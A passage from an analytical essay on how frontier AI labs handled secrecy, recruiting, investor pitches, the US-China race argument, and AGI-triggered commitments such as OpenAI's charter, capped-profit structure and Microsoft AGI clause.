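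Soares's main worry was that nobody can predict what a basic insight will lead to. He gave two examples. Interval arithmetic puts limits on rounding errors but doesn't make calculations faster, so a safety idea like it would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of methods that can. Soares did not know whether MIRI's ideas would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He also reported that researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought for fear of where they might lead, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep everything private.

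MIRI had no product to protect, so its policy is good evidence that fear of AI can by itself make an organization secretive. Soares also had more ordinary reasons, comparing the policy to startups' stealth mode and wanting his staff to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to people who didn't find them useful.

He wrote that the risk of helping others build AI mattered less if AGI was close, because new theory would then have little time to change how people built it. Sutskever, by contrast, wanted more secrecy as AI got closer. They differed because MIRI worked on foundations that might take years to become useful, while a lab like OpenAI would eventually have instructions that a rival could follow at once.

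Soares expected the policy to hurt MIRI by making it harder to recruit and assess researchers, reducing criticism from outside, and leaving donors unable to see whether its work deserved support. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes a turn to policy and outreach, which MIRI had mostly left to others in 2018. Because MIRI kept so much private, outsiders cannot tell whether it had anything dangerous to hide or whether its secrecy prevented any harm.

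### GPT-4 and the two motives

A company that sells AI has a commercial reason for secrecy that MIRI lacked. That reason and MIRI's own often lead to the same behavior, but not for every kind of information.

| What the lab knows | If it fears careless builders | If it fears competitors |
|---|---|---|
| How it trained its best model | Hide it | Hide it |
| How to make models safer | Publish it | Hide it if it improves the product |
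| Where its own models fail | Publish it, or tell whoever can fix it | Hide it |
| How it trained a model that is now obsolete | Publish it | Publish it only if rivals would learn nothing |

Most arguments about secrecy concern training methods for the best models, where safety and commercial motives are hardest to tell apart. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and in 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data, training method or use of computing power. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes this to both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

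Sutskever told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that OpenAI kept the details secret primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason in the future. In another interview that month, which the blogger Boucher quotes, he said of the lab's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", because AGI would be too powerful to open-source. When an interviewer in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) asked whether safety or money had driven the change, he answered that the capability of current models was "still not that high" and that the field was in a competitive phase. He expected safety to become the immediate reason one day.

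Sutskever's answers are strong evidence because the safety explanation would have made OpenAI look better. He seems to have held the same long-run view in 2023 as in 2016, but he said it was not why OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret. The belief in a hard takeoff probably still mattered, because it had led Sutskever to conclude in 2016 that OpenAI could stop sharing its science without betraying its mission. OpenAI therefore did not have to give up a principle when competition made secrecy profitable.

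OpenAI also said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Publishing who those advisers were, what they saw and what they recommended would be useful evidence of a safety motive. Publishing full details of GPT-4 once much stronger models were freely available would be too, since those details could then do little harm.

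### Google DeepMind restricts its papers

OpenAI based GPT-4 on the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at its competitor Google described in a 2017 paper. Early in 2023, Hassabis told an interviewer that the industry had to start thinking about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read the published research without contributing to it. After ChatGPT's success, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told his staff to hold off sharing their work, according to a *Washington Post* report that Slashdot (2023) relayed.

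In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes the report, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the purpose was to protect the company's lead. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers delayed some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models.

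A six-month publication delay fits the commercial motive better than the safety one. Six months is a good part of a product's useful life, but a method that helps a careless developer will still be helpful after the delay. The delay could improve safety in a very fast takeoff, when a six-month lead might be all a careful lab needed, but none of the scientists' reported explanations mentions this.

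Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A lab that feared careless builders would have no reason to hide its own model's poor results. Its reason for holding back the work on OpenAI's models is less clear, because publishing a flaw before OpenAI could fix it might help attackers. These claims come from seven unnamed scientists who spoke to one newspaper, and any whose papers were refused may have been angry about it. Still, seven is a fair number of sources, and Hassabis has since given a similar explanation.

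In January 2026, Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that labs could no longer share some research as openly because of "so much commercial pressure". He called this a shame but understandable. Ten years earlier he had warned Musk that openness was dangerous, but he now attributed his own lab's growing secrecy to commerce. He also said that reduced sharing was one reason AI was advancing more slowly than it could, and that the slower pace might be good. Secrecy may therefore provide some of the time that Alexander wanted, even when labs adopt it for money.

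Employees of other labs doubted that secrecy slows anyone down. Many told Albergotti that researchers change companies so often that the labs might as well publish. If they are right, secrecy works much better against people the labs don't hire than against the rivals it is supposed to stop. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose company Iris.ai makes AI tools for scientists, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. Her business benefits from free research, but DeepMind has also moved people away from that kind of science. By July 2026 it had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, citing the *Financial Times*.

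### What outsiders can see

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI companies each year on how much they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. The companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. The average fell partly because the researchers changed their criteria and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes large drops at individual companies, such as Meta's from 60 to 31. Meta had long been the best-known American advocate of releasing models openly, so a lab can give away a model and still reveal little about how it was made.

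Whether a lab publishes its safety reports is better evidence of its motives than whether it publishes its training methods, because a lab worried about careless builders would want others to learn from its tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. A spokesperson said on April 2 that one was coming, but Google still had not published it a week later (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. These delays suggest that both companies cared more about the launch date than about letting outsiders check their work, though neither refused to publish.

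Anthropic's decision in 2026 to keep its Mythos models from general release is stronger evidence of caution than any lab's silence about training, because withholding a model means giving up sales, while a company loses very little by hiding a training method from rivals. Anthropic's original plan to publish everything except core technical details is close to Bostrom's advice, but a business that wanted a good reputation and few imitators would choose the same plan.

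Because the labs publish so little, outsiders have trouble judging how close the labs are to one another. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google DeepMind had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. It based this on interviews with three current employees and one former employee, and on Gemini 3.5 Pro having missed three release deadlines. DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding. Without their accounts, an outsider could not have known whether the delays meant that the model was weak or that Google was testing it with unusual care.

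Publishing research only partly solves this problem. Karpathy's 2018 count of conference papers, which alarmed Musk, measured how much each lab published, not how good its best system was. Better information about capabilities might have calmed Musk, but it can also intensify a close race, as Bostrom warned and some formal models of races predict.

A lab that cannot see its rivals' progress has to guess how much time it has for safety tests. If it follows Musk's rule of overestimating competitors, it will usually conclude that it has no time to spare. Labs can learn something about one another by hiring each other's staff, but governments and independent safety researchers have fewer ways to find out, and they would have to check whether a secretive lab was as careful as Dr. Good.

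## Winning over staff, investors and governments

A lab that expects a decisive moment needs researchers, investors and cooperative governments before that moment arrives. The labs' leaders told all three much the same thing, that AI will soon determine the long-run future and the right people have to be in the lead when it does. But they named different rivals, warning researchers mostly about Google and officials about China.

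### What OpenAI offered researchers

In November 2015, Greg Brockman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's launch announcement, writing that it had to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion toward humanity winning rather than any one company, which he called the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk thought the planned $100 million in funding would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending, and told Brockman to announce $1 billion. On December 8, Musk told Altman that the opening summary was crucial because "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his own draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer.

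Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, told Democracy Now! that Altman chose OpenAI's mission to recruit talent and win public goodwill. She cited a 2013 blog post in which he quoted a saying that the most successful people build religions. Musk's email supports a narrower claim, because he was describing the purpose of an announcement, not of the mission. Founders who sincerely feared DeepMind would also have needed an announcement that attracted staff.

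The mission did not keep pay low for long. OpenAI's founding team had accepted offers of $175,000 a year. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. The next day OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk the new figures, along with what he knew about pay elsewhere.

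| Employer and researcher | Annual pay or offer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000, plus 0.25 percent of Y Combinator's stock |
| OpenAI, new hires | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| DeepMind, offer to John Schulman | $250,000 in total, perhaps $300,000 after negotiation |
| Google, Ian Goodfellow | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Facebook, Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in stock |
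| Facebook, verbal offer to Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million |

How much pay a researcher gave up to join OpenAI depended on who else wanted to hire them. Zaremba, one of the founders, took a salary of about 22 percent of what Facebook had mentioned to him, though Facebook never put its offer in writing. Brockman's figures imply that the founders' Y Combinator stock was worth about $260,000. Even with that stock, Zaremba's first-year pay would have been well under half of Facebook's offer. Schulman gave up little or nothing by turning down DeepMind, whose counteroffers had prompted the raise. Zaremba's choice is good evidence that he wanted something other than money, but he may have wanted interesting colleagues and research freedom as much as a say in how AGI arrived.

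Some researchers were willing to accept lower pay because they believed in OpenAI's mission. Tulloch, though, was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut, and Brockman asked whether to hold firm on the offer. Musk told him to offer more, because without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

### Effective altruism and career advice

The labs also drew recruits from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization within the movement, has long ranked AI among the world's most pressing problems. It has presented some jobs at leading labs as a way to reduce the risks from AI, while warning that such work can also do harm.

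The case for taking a job at an AI lab is that few people work on AI safety and the whole future may be at stake, so an additional capable person could matter a great deal. Belief in a decisive moment strengthens this case, because outsiders may have no chance to influence a transition that happens quickly inside a company. Another common argument is that somebody else will take the job anyway. That is a reason to join only if the recruit would be more careful than the replacement, and most people are poor judges of whether they would be.

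The movement's donors could also set conditions. In September 2017, Altman told Shivon Zilis that Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was "irked" by OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit. Karnofsky had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

### Sutskever's bunker

By 2023, Sutskever was talking to OpenAI's staff about AGI as an event they would need shelter from. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he told them, according to Hao's book *Empire of AI* (described in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025). He thought governments would want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection, though he assured staff that entering the bunker would be optional. One researcher who was there told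 Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture."

Hao's account is based on the memories of people who were present, and neither OpenAI nor Sutskever answered the reporters' request for comment. The assurance that the bunker would be optional sounds partly like a joke, but it still implies that AGI will have a release date, that the world will be different the next day, and that OpenAI's researchers will be among the most sought-after people alive. Staff who believed this had a flattering reason to stay.

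Employees also had a financial motive. When the board fired Altman that November, a majority of them threatened to leave with him. The investor Thrive had been about to make a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell millions of dollars in shares. Thrive suggested that the deal would go ahead only if Altman returned. Loyalty, belief in the mission and money all favored bringing him back, so it is hard to tell from the threat which of them moved the staff.

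### Resignations on grounds of conscience

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same belief. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic with a public post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

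Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Someone exaggerating the danger to make Anthropic look powerful would have waited for the shares to vest. Coxon also wrote that executives express more fear in private than to the press.

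Two of Coxon's former colleagues backed parts of his account in public while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks's explanation is more complete than Coxon's, which omits commercial pressure.

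Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which independently evaluates the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he described former colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, had left earlier, citing conflicts with the organization's values, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. Many more stayed but objected. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development.

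On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked lab employees to go further. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He accepted that insiders have more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that the labs' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

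One objection is that careless people will run the labs if careful people leave. How serious this is depends on the jobs of those who leave. A lab loses someone who was making its models more capable when a person like Coxon leaves, but someone who was looking for dangers when a person like Benton does, though he may be able to do similar work at METR without answering to the company he is checking. Bengio's request to leave was not limited to employees who make models more capable.

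Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but he wrote that it lacked time "and people like you". He described LawZero as "running our own race", and much of his appeal resembled OpenAI's in 2015: time is short, the leading companies cannot be trusted, and good researchers should join a nonprofit instead. The main difference is that he also wanted everybody to slow down.

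### Anthropic's pitch to investors

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic presented the decisive moment to investors as a reason to fund the company. TechCrunch obtained the slides for Anthropic's next funding round. According to *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Slashdot's summary of the TechCrunch report, the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day.

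In the slides TechCrunch quoted, Anthropic also said it expected such models to begin automating large parts of the economy, and believed that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If that was right, an investor who waited until 2027 to see who was winning would be too late.

This claim fits awkwardly with the race to the top, which works only while Anthropic has rivals worth influencing. The two could be reconciled if "anyone" means newcomers. Two or three leading labs might stay close to one another while everyone else gave up, because a newcomer would have to spend billions on a model that the leaders could undercut by lowering their prices. Investors deciding whether to back Anthropic against OpenAI might well have understood the sentence more broadly.

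Anthropic was right that the best models would be extremely valuable. The company was worth $4.1 billion in the spring of 2023, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion that May, according to Fortune (2026). Its value rose about 235-fold over that period, though early investors' shares rose by less because the company kept issuing new ones. Its annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

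So far, the leaders have not become impossible to catch. OpenAI was well ahead in 2023, but by May 2026 Anthropic's growth had left it "playing catch-up", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put it. Musk launched xAI three months after the slides leaked and was still competing three years later. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest in Safe Superintelligence, which had no product. That investment would make little sense if newcomers could no longer win. But Anthropic's forecast was about the models that come after those of 2026, so it could still come true.

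Anthropic's investors made a great deal of money even though no lab locked in its lead. They could have invested simply because they expected a large and growing market, so their investment is weak evidence that they believed in a decisive moment. The interest of some of OpenAI's early prospective investors is also weak evidence of that belief. In March 2018, Zilis told Musk that four or five large corporations were interested in a deal that would cap their returns at 50 times their investment, and that they seemed willing "just for access reasons".

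By November 2026, investors could also read about the danger in Anthropic's prospectus, which acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Companies selling shares to the public must disclose what could go wrong, and their lawyers prefer to list many risks. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, though it makes it harder for them to dismiss the risk later.

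### From Google to China

OpenAI's founders were already discussing China in the summer of 2017, when Musk forwarded news of China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and used the claim to argue for government funding, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that Kanchwala (2026) summarizes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. The agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the claim a sales pitch. China did have a public plan to lead in AI, but that is very different from a secret crash program to build AGI.

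Brockman had a more alarming idea at about the same time. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had suggested avoiding an arms race by forming a coalition of labs that would work with an international body. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, drawing on the same investigation, recounts that Brockman instead proposed playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a founder of Anthropic, called the plan a prisoner's dilemma. Each country might prefer that nobody paid, but all would pay because none could risk being left out. The plan depended on governments believing in a decisive moment, because a country has little to fear from being late to an ordinary technology.

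OpenAI calls this account of the discussions "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, but former employees stand by it. The company had hired people by telling them that AGI should benefit everyone. When it considered auctioning AGI to governments, several employees talked about quitting, and the company then dropped the plan.

In December 2024, Altman publicly backed Donald Trump to help the United States beat China (Pringle, 2024). Shortly before the inauguration, he told Trump in a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, according to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). A president who hears this may expect to get the credit if AGI goes well and the blame if China achieves it first.

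The argument about China has the same form as Altman's 2015 email about Google: AI is coming anyway, a dangerous rival will get it if we hold back, so we must be first. But "we" now means the United States rather than a company, which suits a lab dealing with officials, who may not care which American company wins. The new version also gives labs an argument against slowing all of them by law. If the rival is Google, Congress could slow every lab at once and nobody would lose ground. Congress has no such power over China, so a lab can argue that any limit on itself would help China.

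### Two arguments for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the national case at length in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, that the labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and that the American government would end up running its own project. He argued that the United States could use part of a comfortable lead to get alignment right, but would have no time for this in a close race. He later started an investment fund with the same name as the essays, so he too took the argument to investors.

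Amodei made a narrower argument in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he defended American limits on selling advanced chips to China. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have the chips. If China also had them, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China didn't have them, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. He wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to build better AI.

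Amodei said the durable advantage was only a possibility, but much of his case depends on it. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling by about four times a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250 million in a year and $16 million in three. Chip controls would therefore delay China from reaching any given level of ability but not prevent it. The delay decides the long-run outcome only if the leader uses it to keep widening its lead.

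On the day Amodei's essay was circulating, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei thought DeepSeek's efficiency was in line with the existing trend. Costs had been falling by three or four times a year, and DeepSeek's model was, by his generous estimate, about half as good on the scaling curve as the leading American ones, so it could have cost about eight times less and still been on trend. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips, within a factor of two or three of the big American labs, so a shortage was unlikely to explain its ingenuity. If those reports were right, this is a good answer about DeepSeek, but it doesn't show what Chinese engineers would do under a much tighter limit.

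Both arguments leave a gap between a country's lead and a company's. If the leading American lab is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of another American lab, it does not have a year for safety work. The labs could use the year only by slowing down together, and Benton points out that companies that agreed to do so might currently face antitrust liability. "Us before China" therefore does not ease the race between American labs unless the government steps in, as Aschenbrenner expected it to.

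### The charge of rationalization

Critics reply that the labs wanted to build AGI first and found reasons afterwards. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race between the two countries a "powerful, yet misleading narrative", because China's strategy puts long-term development ahead of superintelligence. If so, the American labs are mostly racing one another. Bengio rejects both versions of the argument. He thinks neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build such AI safely, so it hardly matters who gets there first.

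The history gives the critics some support. The dangerous rival changed from Google in 2015 to China by 2017 and "less responsible" competitors by 2026, but speakers still concluded that their own lab should go ahead. This pattern is consistent with rationalization, but also with there really having been several dangerous rivals. DeepSeek's models showed that Chinese companies could come close to the frontier, whatever their government's strategy was.

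Altman seems more open to the charge than Amodei. NonZero Newsletter, which criticizes both companies for playing "the China card" in their lobbying, describes Amodei's position as more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. Amodei had a commercial interest in export controls, which would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but supporting them also drew him into a public quarrel with Nvidia. Altman's reported claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project came with a request for money and, as far as the agencies could tell, was untrue.

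The labs' leaders have also weakened the premise that nobody can stop. In 2015 Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI. But in September 2026, according to the letter by Bengio, who spoke at the same session, Altman told the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio compared the session with 1946, when the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Bengio told the story to urge lab employees to act, but it is also the best historical evidence for people who say they cannot stop alone.

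## Contracts and charters written for the arrival of AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first. Neither superpower had been willing to be the first to leave the nuclear arms race in 1946. OpenAI later included terms about AGI in its contract with Microsoft, much as DeepMind's founders had done in their agreement with Google.

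Like a fire insurance policy, a promise about AGI needs an event that people can observe, someone to judge whether it has happened, and a party that has agreed in advance to bear the loss. The event might be obvious in a sudden takeoff, but if progress is gradual, someone has to pick a date, and the people with the most at stake will disagree about it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even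 chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing would give a careful leading lab more time. Suppose that lab needs six months for safety work and is two months ahead of OpenAI. If the next lab is eight months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal gives the leader enough time to finish. But if the next lab is only three months behind, the withdrawal gains the leader a single month, which is not enough. The promise therefore made most sense in a contest between two labs, which is roughly how OpenAI's founders saw their contest with DeepMind. To keep it, though, OpenAI's leaders might have had to certify DeepMind as "value-aligned", even though they had feared that its head could create an AGI dictatorship.

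OpenAI's own leaders, not an outside judge, would decide whether a rival had good values, was careful enough, and had a better-than-even chance of success. They would have to estimate the progress of a lab that was probably hiding its research, and if they answered yes, they would have to give up the work they had founded the company to do.

By late 2026, people who had built these systems disagreed about whether AGI was years away or already here. In 2025 Sutskever had put comparable systems 5 to 20 years away, and Amodei had expected them in 2026 or 2027. Brockman said at a September 3, 2026 briefing on the model GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. If Brockman is right, and he meant AGI as the charter defines it, no rival can get there first and the promise has lapsed without OpenAI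 having to give anything up. He was speaking for himself while promoting a product, so his remark is hardly a formal finding, though the charter provides no procedure for making one.

If Brockman is wrong, the result depends on whether "success" means building AGI first or building it at all. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and four labs are equally likely to be first. If success means being first, each lab has a 20 percent chance, and none meets the trigger, which requires more than 50 percent. A lab would meet it only if it had a more than 62.5 percent chance of being first when somebody does build AGI, because 62.5 percent of 80 is 50. If success means building AGI at all, and the four labs would finish within a few months of one another, each has nearly an 80 percent chance of succeeding within the two years, so all of them meet the trigger,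 including OpenAI. The charter's example fits the second reading, but its condition that the rival be close to building AGI "before we do" fits the first. When several labs are nearly level, there is no single project for the others to help under either reading.

Anthropic is the most obvious candidate for the safety-conscious project to which OpenAI's charter commits it to surrender the AGI race. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes an essay arguing that Anthropic's methods and culture meet the charter's description, so OpenAI should give way to it. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who resigned over what he called its hubristic gamble, would disagree. Safe Superintelligence fits the description at least as well, but it has published so little that OpenAI could not honestly estimate its chances of success.

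OpenAI and Anthropic have also struggled to agree on much smaller commitments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they negotiated a deal to test each other's models, which reached the contract stage before it collapsed. That deal would have let each company keep its products, staff and plans, while OpenAI would have to give up a good part of all three to keep the charter's promise.

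### Altman's new principles

On April 26, 2026, Altman listed five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He neither repeated nor withdrew the charter's promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but that goes beyond what Altman wrote, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Still, if OpenAI meant to keep such an unusual promise, it would probably have mentioned it in a new statement of its principles.

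The closest thing to a replacement for the charter's commitment to drop out so that a careful leader could finish is in the principle on resilience. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems, before it goes further. OpenAI would then pause alongside others and later carry on, rather than withdraw. This suits a field with several strong labs better, because one lab's withdrawal gains so little time when the others are close. It is also much easier for OpenAI to put off, because Altman gave no probability or deadline and did not say who would decide that such a period had begun.

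He also promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". But he did not explain what had happened to the promise to stop competing, the most demanding one in the charter.

Altman had written on his personal blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" which "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". Musk had used the same image against DeepMind in 2015. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Like the new principle, this would depend on other labs joining, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had promised to act even if nobody else did.

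### Capped profit

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise money for computing. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives two reasons for the cap. It would help share AGI's benefits, and it would remove an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

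The second reason is sound for very large payoffs. Suppose a safe plan is certain to return 100 times an investment, while a reckless plan has a 1 in 10 chance of returning 10,000 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 1,000 times the investment on average, ten times as much as the safe plan. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the reckless plan returns 10 times on average, and an investor would choose the safe plan.

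The cap has no effect on gambles whose returns stay below it. For example, if a safe plan returns 5 times the investment and a reckless plan has a 1 in 10 chance of returning 80 times, the reckless plan is still better on average, returning 8 times the investment. An investor in a company that grows gradually may face choices like this for many years. The cap would change that investor's incentives mainly near a decisive moment, when one company might capture an enormous part of the world's wealth.

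Unlike the charter's promise, the cap depended on something easy to observe, the amount an investor had received. It failed because OpenAI needed far more money than its founders had expected, and later investors, who didn't want their returns capped, made some of their funding conditional on a more ordinary structure. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with normal shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. It also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

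Altman had given his reason in a letter to employees that May, writing that the cap made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. This is unusually direct evidence that the founders designed part of the company around a single winner. His argument is a fairly good response to the worry about sharing the benefits, because competition limits what any one company can earn. It is a much weaker response to the worry about dangerous deployment, because a company with many rivals has more reason to release a system before it is ready. The argument was also convenient for OpenAI, since investors wanted the cap gone.

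### Microsoft's AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI if OpenAI achieved it. This let the founders sell early products to pay for computers without selling AGI, which they thought would matter most. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording through several versions.

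| Version | What AGI would do | How the companies would know |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fall outside Microsoft's license | OpenAI would decide |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Fall outside Microsoft's license | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | End Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its rights to research methods if it came before the end of 2030 | An expert panel would check OpenAI's declaration |
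| April 2026 | Nothing | They no longer need to |

In the first version of the agreement, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived, and OpenAI had a large interest in the result. Declaring AGI would free the company from its most important commercial partner, Microsoft, to which it also paid 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft had just as strong a reason to deny that any system was AGI. The charter's definition would not have settled a dispute between them, because it does not specify which work counts, how to measure performance, or what share of jobs makes up "most".

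The second version replaced the technical question with a financial one. The Information, a technology news site, reported that under the 2023 agreement AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. Because Microsoft was one of those investors, the test protected it from losing its license before OpenAI could afford to pay Microsoft's capped return.

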